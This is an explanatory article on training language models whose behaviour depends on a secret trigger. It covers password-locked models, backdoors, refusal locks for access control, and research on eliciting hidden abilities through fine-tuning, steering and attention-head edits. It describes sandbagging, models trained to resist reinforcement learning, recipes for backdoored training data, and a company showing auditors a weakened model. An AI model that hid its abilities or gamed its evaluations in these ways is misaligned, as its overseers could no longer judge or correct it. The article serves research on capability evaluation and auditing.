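# Locking language model behaviour behind a trigger by fine-tuning

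## What a trigger-dependent lock is and what it is used for

A language model has a trigger-dependent lock when it has been trained to behave one way if its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and another way if it doesn't. The trigger is often a password at the start of the prompt, but it can also be a phrase, a date or a writing format. For example, a locked model might discuss medicine only with users who supply a secret string, or write good code only when one odd sentence comes before the problem.

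Developers make the trigger work by fine-tuning the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, until its behaviour depends on the trigger. That dependence is stored in the model's weights, so no separate program checks the password.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Fine-tuning starts from a set of prompts, each with the answer that the developers want. A number called the loss measures how improbable the model still finds those answers. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

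L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. A wanted token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss; at probability 0.9 it adds about 0.11. Training works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

Supervised fine-tuning is the basic form of the procedure. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it uses the same next-token loss as the model's original training, but developers compute the loss only on the answer tokens, so the model is trained to produce the answers but not the prompts.

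In preference training, each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This gives the model examples of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning does not.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays frozen. The standard method is *LoRA* (2021), which adds small matrices to each layer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. An operator can attach an adapter for one customer and leave it off for the next.

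Refusal training uses either kind of loss, with refusals as the target answers. Ordinary safety training trains the model to refuse harmful requests, while a refusal lock trains it to refuse requests without the trigger, even harmless ones.

### The lock and the backdoor

To make a lock, developers prepare two sets of examples from the same stock of prompts. In one set the prompt contains the trigger and the answer shows some behaviour. In the other the trigger is missing and the answer withholds that behaviour. Since the prompts are otherwise alike, the model can lower its loss on both sets only by responding to the trigger. Any later query then falls into one of four boxes:

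| | Behaviour shown | Behaviour withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | Unlocked, as intended | Failure: the trigger does not open the lock |
| Trigger absent | Failure: the lock leaks | Locked, as intended |

The scheme is the same whatever the behaviour is. A password lock makes an ability, such as solving mathematics problems, available only with the trigger, while a classic backdoor makes the model harmful only with the trigger.

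Backdoors preceded trigger-dependent locks. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs that worked normally on ordinary images but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Training in one such trigger, a yellow Post-it note, lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on images the customer has held back. The attacker's network must pass that check and still misbehave when the trigger appears. The customer also fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect stickers and must train the detector into the same weights as everything else.

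A backdoor attack becomes an access control when the triggered training examples have good answers and the untriggered ones have bad answers. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as close to a backdoor attack, with this difference. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) had already proposed image classifiers that work only when a designed mark is in the image. A recent example, in *Authority Backdoor* (2025), reaches 94.13% accuracy on a ten-class image test with its trigger and 6.02% without it. Random guessing would score about 10%. The locked model does worse, presumably because its makers trained it on deliberately wrong labels for images without the trigger.

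The term "password-locked model", and the idea of locking a language model's abilities to test evaluators, go back to Roger's *Password-locked models*, an August 2023 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Roger called these models "reverse Trojans" (a Trojan is a backdoored model) and argued that the reversal matters in practice. Many methods for cleaning a backdoored model rely on a set of inputs where the model shows only the desired behaviour, and they try to suppress whatever deviates from it. A tester who faces a password-locked model has no such set, and wants to spread the rare, good behaviour to all inputs. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast with Sleeper Agents, a study of models with harmful triggered behaviour. Sleeper Agents aimed to remove the triggered behaviour,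 while the password-locking study aimed to bring it out.

A trigger can also switch an ability off. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, call this backdoor-triggered underperformance. The model performs normally until a hidden trigger appears.

In the discussion under *Password-locked models*, one reader asked what a trained lock offers over a hard-coded password check that routes queries to either a good model or a bad one. One answer was that an inspector with access to the code would see the check, whereas a developer who trained the lock into the weights could delete the training data and leave nothing so obvious to find. Another was that researchers want to train the locked model further and watch what happens, which they couldn't do with a switch between two models.

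### Having an ability and showing it

A password-locked model scores badly on a test that it could pass. To describe such cases, Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the ability themselves. In their example, translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

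An ability is *hidden* from someone, such as a developer or an outside auditor, if some prompt brings it out but that person does not know the prompt. The same ability can be hidden from an auditor but not from someone who has the password. Abilities can also be hidden unintentionally. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier findings that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

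These definitions are informal. One successful prompt proves that a model has an ability, but no number of failed prompts proves that it lacks one, since the right prompt may be hard to find. The definition also deliberately excludes abilities that a model shows only after further fine-tuning, even a little. That suits a product that people can reach only through prompts, but it is too narrow for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

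Elicitation is any method of bringing out an ability that a model has but does not show. A model sandbags when it conceals an ability by underperforming on an evaluation. When an ordinary model scores low, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or only needs the right prompt. If adding a password makes the score jump, the model already had the ability, provided that the password itself gives no help with the task. Taylor and colleagues made this condition a rule for the models in their experiment.

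### Three uses with different aims

The commercial use is access control. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, imagine a chatbot company that sells mathematics or coding as separate paid features. Su and colleagues consider a firm that leaks the access key to its fine-tuned model. An intruder with the key would still lack the phrase that unlocks the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, want licensed clinicians to get medical answers that the general public does not, while everyone gets answers to ordinary questions.

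The locked response should be an open refusal in all of these cases, so that customers know they need authorisation and don't unknowingly act on a degraded answer. He et al. also ask that the refusal withstand adversarial prompts and the sharing of credentials between customers, that the unlocked features work as well as before, and that the scheme extend to many features and clients. Their own system uses no password and instead attaches refusal adapters according to the customer's identity. The lock's existence need not be secret. Su et al. assume that an intruder knows about it and lacks only the exact trigger words.

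Safety researchers, by contrast, need a model with a hidden ability they already know about, so that they can test whether a method finds it. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse, because researchers give it a known flaw and test ways to detect or repair that flaw. The locked model usually copies a weaker model's answers, because an evaluator would notice an open refusal at once, which would spoil the test. Roger proposed occasionally giving locked models to evaluation teams to check whether the teams estimated the models' abilities correctly.

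An evaluation's failure on a password-locked model seems to be stronger evidence than its success. Roger thought that if an evaluation misses a password-locked ability, a capable model that was deceiving its evaluators could probably evade it too, but an evaluation that detects the locked ability may still miss the deception. Taylor and colleagues also warn that elicitation may overcome a trained-in lock more easily than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

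An attacker wants users of the model neither to find the trigger nor to suspect that one exists. The model then passes its checks but misbehaves for anyone who knows what to type. Whether a lock is a backdoor therefore depends more on who has been told about it than on how it is built. Roger's post describes a case in between. A company that faces rules on powerful models could password-lock its own product, show auditors the weak version and keep the strong one for itself. Such a model is technically the same as the model organism a researcher builds. Roger concluded that auditors who can only send prompts to such a company's model cannot establish what it is able to do.

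### Measuring a lock

Four measures describe how well a lock works. The *unlocked pass rate* is the fraction of queries that get through with the trigger, and should be near 100%. The *locked pass rate* is the fraction that get through without it, and should be near 0%. *Task accuracy* is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly, normally measured with the trigger present. The *refusal rate* is the fraction of prompts the finished model refuses.

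"Getting through" here means getting any answer other than a refusal. Su and colleagues, who use both pass rates, define a pass as a correct answer, but for one Llama model they report an unlocked pass rate of 100% and an accuracy of 61.62% on the same questions. Those figures make sense together only if a pass is any answer that is not a refusal.

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model with a refusal lock, once with the trigger and once without. The numbers are invented:

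| | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 38 | 1 |
| Refusals | 2 | 97 |

The unlocked pass rate is 98% and the locked pass rate is 3%. The refusal rate is 2% with the trigger and 97% without it. Task accuracy is 60%, counting the two refusals with the trigger as failures. These are over-refusals, since a user with the trigger should get an answer. To measure how much the lock lowers accuracy, the tester also needs a copy of the model with the same fine-tuning but no lock. If that copy scores 63%, the lock has lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

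The refusal rate is different from the *refusal share* (β), the fraction of the original training examples that the developers turned into refusals. Su and colleagues call β the "refusal rate", but the two numbers can differ widely. With β at 10%, most of their models refused nearly every question that came without the trigger.

Now suppose that the lock makes the model imitate a weaker one. The model answers all 100 questions both with and without the trigger, getting 60 right with it and 15 without it. Because it never refuses, its pass rate is 100% both times, and that measure does not detect the lock. Only the 45-point gap in accuracy reveals it, and an auditor without the trigger sees only the 15 correct answers.

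## Locks that imitate a weaker model, and how further training opens them

If a locked model answers 15 out of 100 questions correctly without its password and 60 with it, an auditor who can fine-tune the model may be able to recover the missing 45 with a little more training, even without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues measured how well this works by locking models on several tasks and then trying to recover the hidden ability through training alone.

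### Building the lock

Their recipe needs two policies, a policy being anything that produces answers to prompts, such as a model or an answer key. The strong policy, π_strong, gives the best answers the researchers could get, and the weak policy, π_weak, gives much worse ones. For each problem x they drew an answer y from both policies. They put the password (pwd) around the problem only where the answer came from the strong policy. The training set is the union of the two groups:

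D_lock = {(x, y) : y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ∼ π_strong(x)}

where ∼ means "drawn from".

For the code lock, they first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters, on solutions written by GPT-4 to get the strong policy. To get the weak policy, they fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong policy as well as it could. Finally, they trained the original DeepSeek-Coder on the union, with the ordinary supervised loss on the answer tokens. Training ran for eight passes over the problems, with fresh answers from both policies before each pass. The locked model and the strong policy start from the same base model, so the locked model should be able to learn everything the password is supposed to bring out.

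The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the start and end of the prompt. In 80% of the weak examples, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password in the same places, such as a few chess moves or a remark about swordfish. Without these decoys, the model might have learned to give good answers after any odd sentence.

They used different models for different tasks:

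| Task | Model to be locked | Weak model it imitates | Strong policy | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-4 solutions | GPT-4 solutions |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | The same model, unchanged | GPT-4 solutions |
| Code critiques | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | The same model after supervised and preference training | Reference critiques |
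| MMLU | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers from the answer key | Correct answers from the answer key |

The code task has 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 can solve. MATH has 12,500 mathematics problems that require written-out reasoning. In the critique task, the model sees a faulty program and must explain what is wrong with it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. Each MMLU training prompt also included one correctly solved example, so the model learned to answer badly even right after seeing a correct answer.

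Greenblatt and colleagues split each task's problems into four parts, using 10% to train the weak policy, 40% to train the lock, 30% to try to open it and 20% for testing. A model that does well after unlocking therefore can't be repeating answers it saw while being locked or unlocked.

### Why the weak policy has to attempt the task

Without fine-tuning, Pythia-1B often makes no real attempt at these problems. If DeepSeek-Coder learned to imitate that, its output would have little to do with the question. So the researchers first trained Pythia on the strong policy's answers, after which it wrote text that looked like solutions but was mostly wrong.

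They wanted to represent a well-resourced developer or auditor who suspects that a model is more capable than it appears. This person can nearly always get the model to attempt a task, if only by training it on poor human-written demonstrations, but can't be sure whether its poor attempts are the best it can do.

The attempts also matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the good ones. A model that tries to answer will sometimes be right by luck, and training can reinforce those answers. There would be none to reinforce if a refusal lock made the model decline every question.

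### Opening the lock with demonstrations

In *Password-locked models*, Roger predicted that prompting would underestimate a locked model's capabilities, that reinforcement learning sometimes would, and that supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations would not. The later experiments mostly supported these predictions.

For the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it needed more because a multiple-choice answer is only one letter, so each example carries less information and is easier to memorise. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens, and nearly all of them differ from what the weak policy would have written. Training on one demonstration also worked in the UK AI Security Institute's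 audit, run by Taylor and colleagues.

When training on one demonstration, the researchers repeated it between 256 and 1,024 times, so training took more than one step. They chose the number of repetitions that gave the best average test score, which slightly inflates the results, although an auditor who can grade answers could do much the same.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought accuracy on code, MATH and MMLU close to what the model achieves with the password, but accuracy on critiques fell well short. Preference training had made the strong policy's critiques better than the reference critiques that the researchers used as demonstrations. When they used the strong policy's own critiques instead, accuracy came very close to the level with the password.

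Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked ability, however many were used. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a middling model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model has hidden abilities, demonstrations from a weaker predecessor may not fully reveal them.

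On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak policy's own bad answers slightly improved it, and nobody has explained this well. The effect was strongest with about four times as many repetitions as the main experiments used, and it can account for only a small part of the improvement from good demonstrations. The researchers tried several ways to train locks without this weakness and found a reliable one only for MMLU, where they trained on the answer key instead of another model's probabilities.

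The kind of trigger made little difference. One variant used the format of the problem instead of a password. The model solved mathematics problems well when they were in English with ordinary notation, and badly when they were in Spanish with plain-text notation. Training on a few good answers in Spanish opened this lock as easily as the others, though the locking data contained no good answers in that format.

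Prompting was much worse than training at opening the locks. On MATH, up to ten solved examples in the prompt did not raise accuracy. Neither did two well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), one of which asks the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Only the password or something very close to it worked. However, Greenblatt and colleagues did not design these locks to resist clever prompting, and they advise against using them to judge prompting methods.

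### From one subject to another, and from one password to another

An auditor may have good demonstrations for only some of a model's abilities. Someone checking for dangerous biology, for instance, might have only harmless mathematics demonstrations to train it on. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on the others.

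On MATH, unlocking generalised completely across subjects and difficulty levels. Training on algebra demonstrations restored performance on geometry as much as training on a mixture of all subjects did, and training on easy problems restored performance on hard ones. On MMLU, generalisation was usually good but varied with the subject of the demonstrations. When one model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations for either task helped with both.

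Then they gave each domain its own password. The model had to answer well only if the prompt contained the right password for its subject, and to imitate the weak policy if the prompt contained another subject's password. Despite the separate passwords, demonstrations from one domain still opened the others about as well as before, even when there were only a few demonstrations.

The separate passwords also made the locks worse. They raised accuracy without the password and lowered it with the password, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart, such as different difficulty levels of the same kind of problem. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants to sell abilities separately, because a customer allowed to fine-tune the model on one feature may unlock the others.

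Locking also spreads across domains. When the researchers left one domain out of the locking data, the model still underperformed in it without the password, and demonstrations from that domain were no more effective at opening the lock than usual. One interpretation Greenblatt and colleagues offer is that answering correctly in general stays more salient to the model than answering correctly in a particular domain such as biology. If so, training adjusts something like a single setting for whether to answer well, and a few examples from any domain can reverse it.

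### Reinforcement learning needs some lucky answers

Sometimes people can recognise a good answer even though nobody can write good demonstrations. This may be the normal case once models are better at a task than their human evaluators. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried to open the locks by training only on grades, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

One of their methods, expert iteration, trains the locked model over 50 rounds. In each round, the model writes one answer to each of 640 problems, the researchers keep the best 64 answers (breaking ties at random), and the model trains on those.

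The locked model's accuracy at the start matters, as an invented example shows. If 1% of its answers are correct, a round of 640 will contain about six correct answers, and all six will be among the 64 that the model trains on. About 10% of the answers it learns from are then correct, so the next round starts from a higher accuracy. If only 0.1% of its answers are correct, more than half of all rounds will contain no correct answer, and in those rounds the model will train on 64 randomly chosen mistakes.

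On code and critiques, expert iteration and repeated rounds of preference training on pairs of the model's own answers each recovered most of the hidden ability. But both methods depended on how good the weak policy was. Pythia-1B is very bad at MATH, so a model that imitated it rarely found a solution by chance, and unlocking went poorly. A locked model trained to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution gave reinforcement learning no useful outputs to reinforce. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality and then with reinforcement learning often worked better and faster than reinforcement learning alone.

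A model could exploit this weakness by never trying the answers that would earn a reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on unrelated tasks.

### Models locked from the start

All of these locks came from a short round of fine-tuning on a finished model. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which further training can easily undo. Perhaps the locks opened so easily only because they were added so late in training.

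To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million parameters, on a toy task. The model has to apply a series of functions, drawn from a set of 32 simple ones that each turn four digits into another four. For example, applying function 3 to 1 6 1 8 might give 0 9 0 7, and applying function 5 to that might give 0 0 7 9. The strong policy applies every function correctly, while the weak policy treats half of them as if they did nothing.

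Some of the models learned the lock from the first training step, while others first learned the task without it and acquired the lock later through fine-tuning. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same accuracy. Among the fine-tuned models, those that had seen more locking data were harder to unlock. But even for the models locked from the start, a small number of demonstrations was enough. The timing of the lock therefore matters somewhat, although a toy task with tiny models is weak evidence about what would happen if someone built a lock into the main training of a large model.

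### The lock redirects the ability and does not erase it

If training on one worked solution sharply raises a model's accuracy on hundreds of unseen problems, the model must already have had the knowledge, because a single solution can't teach it mathematics. The training must have changed whether the model uses that knowledge. The spread of the improvement across subjects also supports this conclusion, since algebra solutions contain very little geometry.

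An imitation lock therefore offers little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model and has a few good answers. Anyone who downloads the weights is in that position.

Methods meant to remove knowledge from a model often turn out to be similar to these locks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that hazardous biological knowledge could be brought back after every "unlearning" procedure tested, and that fine-tuning was especially effective. Fine-tuning may have partly retaught the knowledge, however, so it is less certain that the knowledge had remained in the model. With a password-locked model, we know the ability is still there because the password alone brings it out.

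### Why naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that these results may not fully carry over to models that nobody locked on purpose. A password-locked model can use one simple rule: answer well if the password is present. If a model hides an ability for other reasons, its behaviour might depend on context in much more complicated ways, and its internal computations could be quite different.

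The strong behaviour is also unusually prominent in these models because the researchers trained it directly. During locking, the model produced thousands of good answers to this kind of problem. Even if a good answer is very unlikely without the password, it may still be easier to elicit than an ability that a model picked up incidentally and has rarely used. The researchers suggest that future test models could hide something that the base model does only occasionally, or something that emerges from several simpler skills learned separately.

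The test of reinforcement learning may also have been too easy. The weak policy had learned to imitate the strong one, so its attempts included some correct answers and many nearly correct ones. A model that hides an ability outside an experiment might never produce anything worth rewarding.

I think the point about prominence is the most important of these for the one-demonstration result, because it could explain both why the unlocking took so little data and why it spread so far.

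Greenblatt and colleagues also did not model a developer who deliberately makes a lock resistant to retraining. Other researchers have since tried something close to this.

### Circuit-broken locks

Ordinary locking trains only the model's outputs, so it can leave most of the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, unchanged. Circuit breaking trains the activations too. When added to a password lock, it pushes the activations on a prompt without the password away from those that would produce a good answer.

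*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of lock to compare elicitation methods. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

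Le and colleagues then showed that the failure of steering depended on how it was done. They compared a model's activations with and without the password and took the average difference, which gives a direction v of length 1. The product h·v measures how far an activation h lies along that direction. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they replaced this value with t\*, the value it has when the model is unlocked:

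h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

They did this at no more than five layers, without changing any weights. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy gap between the locked and unlocked states on a multiple-choice science test. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%.

The experiment also suggests that the lock works like a switch. In one small model, the value along v was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As Le and colleagues raised it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply about 61% of the way (at roughly +31) and then levelled off. A push that stops short of this threshold therefore has very little effect, which is how they explain the earlier failures of steering.

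An auditor would struggle to use the method as it stands, because finding t\* requires examples of the model's behaviour while it is unlocked. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples are enough, and they can come from a harmless subject. Examples from school science recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A version that used no password recovered only about 28%.

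Circuit breaking stopped the method altogether. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken lock on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where their edit made the model slightly worse, recovering −11% of the gap. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. They describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed", since the model still scored within four percentage points of its original accuracy with the password, and removing the circuit-breaking adapter brought back the ordinary lock. According to them, the edit failed because the model diverts its activations afresh every time it computes a token, so later layers undo any fixed correction made earlier.

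They also tested their edit on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and a multiple-choice test overstated how far the edit opened the lock. Judged by which answer letter the model preferred, the edit recovered 89% of the gap. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for only 35%.

### Editing attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to find which parts of a model change when it underperforms. They looked at attention heads, which carry information between tokens and number in the thousands in a large model.

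They borrowed their approach from neuroscience, where researchers map which brain regions are active together. They gave a model 400 MMLU questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt encouraging wrong answers. For every pair of heads, they measured how strongly the two outputs varied together across the questions, and kept the strongest 25% of pairs as connections. They then sorted the heads into communities, groups with many connections among themselves, and counted how many of these connections each head lost when the model was underperforming.

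Connections within communities decreased in all four models tested, under each of four sorting methods. The drop was only 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all possible connections, but rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored some of the suppressed accuracy. On Mistral-24B, MMLU accuracy rose from about 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22%. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points in any model.

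Those models were following an instruction to do badly, which is different from a lock in the weights. For trained locks, Niyigaba and colleagues used Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. They had no honest state to compare with unless they used the password, so they made a substitute by prefilling the response, that is, by starting the model's answer with a phrase that commits it to being correct. They also developed a learned version of their method, which begins with the chosen heads switched off and then trains a few parameters per head on correct demonstrations. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

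| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruct model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled response | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Learned edits to attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

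The learned edits beat both kinds of fine-tuning on three of the four models. Prompting with a prefilled response or five solved examples did at least as well as the edits on every model except the circuit-broken instruct model, where the edits led by 11 points. Prompting requires no training or access to the model's internals, so it makes sense for an auditor to try it first.

Fine-tuning worked surprisingly badly on the ordinary password locks, given how well it had worked for Greenblatt and colleagues and for Le and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison, while multiple-choice locks had needed hundreds in the earlier work. The results also varied a lot between runs. Prompting worked far better on these locks than on the 2024 ones, so a lock's resistance to prompting seems to depend heavily on how it was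 trained.

The same goes for circuit breaking. Fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken base model to 58%, but barely changed the score of the model with Le and colleagues' own lock. The 58% may also overstate how useful the model is, if it sometimes picks the right letter but can't write a coherent explanation.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried simply switching off heads in one of the original imitation locks, the DeepSeek-Math model that copies Pythia-1B, but accuracy reached only about 11%. Their method has done best on multiple-choice questions, and they do not claim to have shown that the lost connections cause the underperformance.

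## Locks that refuse: training with a combined loss

A refusal lock is simpler than an imitation lock because it doesn't need a weaker model to copy. Its locked response can be one fixed sentence, such as "Sorry, I don't know." But refusing is easy to learn, and a model that refuses every prompt, with or without the trigger, does perfectly on the refusal examples. The developer therefore needs another loss term that rises whenever the model refuses a prompt it should answer.

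The usual solution is to add the two parts together:

L = L_answer + L_refuse

IdentityLock, SudoLM and Locket all train the model on a sum of two loss terms. The answer term is low when the model answers the prompts it is meant to answer, and the refusal term is low when it refuses the others. The three methods differ in which prompts the model should refuse and in how they keep its other answers good.

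### One supervised loss on two sets of prompts

Su and colleagues designed IdentityLock for firms that fine-tune a commercial model through its maker's API. Such a firm uploads training examples and gets access to a fine-tuned model, but it has little control over the training itself. It may not be able to add a term to the loss, so the lock has to be in the examples.

The firm starts with N questions and answers (x, y) from its own field. It chooses some wake words t that contain the model's name, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", and builds two sets of examples:

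D_lock = {(t + x, y)}

D_refusal = {(x, y_no)}

In D_lock, the wake words come before the question and the answer stays the same. In D_refusal, the question stays the same and a refusal, y_no, replaces the answer. Su and colleagues call D_lock the "locked dataset", which is a little confusing, since it contains the examples of unlocked behaviour. Fine-tuning then minimises

L(θ) = mean over D_lock of ℓ(y | t + x; θ) + mean over D_refusal of ℓ(y_no | x; θ)

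where ℓ is the ordinary next-token loss on the answer.

The answer term teaches the model to do the firm's task and to respond after the wake words. Without this term, the only examples would be refusals of plain questions. The model would probably refuse questions with the wake words too, because no example would show that they make a difference. If the firm dropped the refusal term instead, every training prompt would begin with the wake words, but the loss would not penalise the model for answering without them. The model would most likely answer either way, because it doesn't need the wake words to answer the question.

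Su and colleagues describe two ways to divide the original examples. In the *separate* split, each example goes into only one of the sets. In the *overlap* split, every example goes into D_lock, and some of them also go into D_refusal. For 1,000 original examples, the numbers are:

| Split | Refusal share (β) | Answers with wake words | Refusals | Refusals as a fraction of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
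| Separate | 10% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Overlap | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Separate | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Overlap | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

With the separate split, every example that becomes a refusal is one fewer from which the model can learn the task, and at β = 100% there are none left. The overlap split keeps all the answers but makes training slightly longer. It also gives the model matched pairs, in which the same question gets an answer with the wake words and a refusal without them. The separate split has no such pairs, but since the firm chooses the refusals at random, the model still can't predict from a question's subject whether to refuse it. Su and colleagues mostly used the separate split with β at 10%. They reasoned that D_lock should be as large as possible because the model has to learn the whole task from it, whereas refusing is a small side task that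 should interfere with the main one as little as possible.

With either split, the training set must contain no clean examples, meaning plain questions with their correct answers. Suppose a firm adds the wake words to 60% of its examples, turns 10% into refusals and leaves 30% unchanged. Three quarters of the plain questions would then have real answers. A model that fitted this data as well as possible would refuse a new plain question only about 25% of the time, so the lock would be nearly useless.

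The pseudocode in the IdentityLock paper appears to swap the two splits, so the paper's text is the better guide for implementation. Under the label "Overlap", the pseudocode adds the wake words only to the examples that did not become refusals, which is the separate split. Under the other label, it adds them to every example, which is the overlap split, and puts them after the question instead of before it.

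*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a later system that extends the overlap split to every example. Each example appears twice, once with a key and the answer, and once with no key and a short block marker in place of the answer. Training uses one ordinary next-token loss for both versions. General, coding and mathematics requests have separate keys.

Khan also adds a barrier outside the loss. Software scrambles the model's activations just before the model turns them into word probabilities. It reorders them, flips some signs and applies a few reflections, then reverses the scrambling if given the correct key. In normal service, if a request has no key, the server returns the block marker without running the model. Much of the protection therefore comes from ordinary software rather than the weights, and Khan assumes that an attacker cannot remove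 or bypass that software.

### The averaging rule is also a weight

IdentityLock's formula and pseudocode also weight the two training sets differently, which matters for refusal locks in general. The formula averages the loss over each set separately and adds the two averages, so D_lock and D_refusal count equally whatever their sizes. The pseudocode merges the sets and draws small random batches from the mixture, so the larger set counts for more.

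As an illustration, suppose that a training set has 900 answers of 100 tokens each and 100 refusals of 5 tokens each. That makes 90,000 answer tokens and 500 refusal tokens. The weight of the refusals in the loss depends on how the developer averages it:

| Averaging rule | Weight of the answers | Weight of the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Average each set, then add | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all examples | 90% | 10% |
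| Average over all tokens | 99.45% | 0.55% |

With the same data and the same β, the refusals count about 18 times as much when the developer averages by example as when they average by token, and about 90 times as much under the formula. The averaging rule therefore also weights the refusal term, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

The effect depends on the length of the answers. If the 900 answers also had 5 tokens each, as answers to multiple-choice questions might, the refusals would have a weight of 10% under token averaging too. Su and colleagues tested both multiple-choice questions and medical dialogues, so the same share of refusals could have had quite different weights across their experiments.

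Batch size can also affect the weight of the refusals, because many training programs average the loss over the tokens in each batch and then weight every batch equally. If each batch contains one example, this is the same as averaging by example, and the refusals have a weight of 10%. With large mixed batches, their weight falls towards 0.55%.

A developer who controls the loss can correct for this by multiplying the loss on refusal tokens by a constant. In the example, a factor of 20 makes the 500 refusal tokens count as 10,000, which brings their weight back to 10%. A firm that fine-tunes through an API may not be able to do this, and would then have to change the data. It could include 2,000 short refusals for every 900 answers, or write much longer refusals.

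A weight of 0.55% may still be enough. Every refusal has the same wording, so once the model has written "Sorry", the remaining tokens are almost certain and add very little to the loss. The model mostly has to learn to begin its response to a plain question with that word. A 100-token answer takes far more learning, and it is different for every question.

### Learning from pairs of responses

IdentityLock uses supervised fine-tuning, while SudoLM uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

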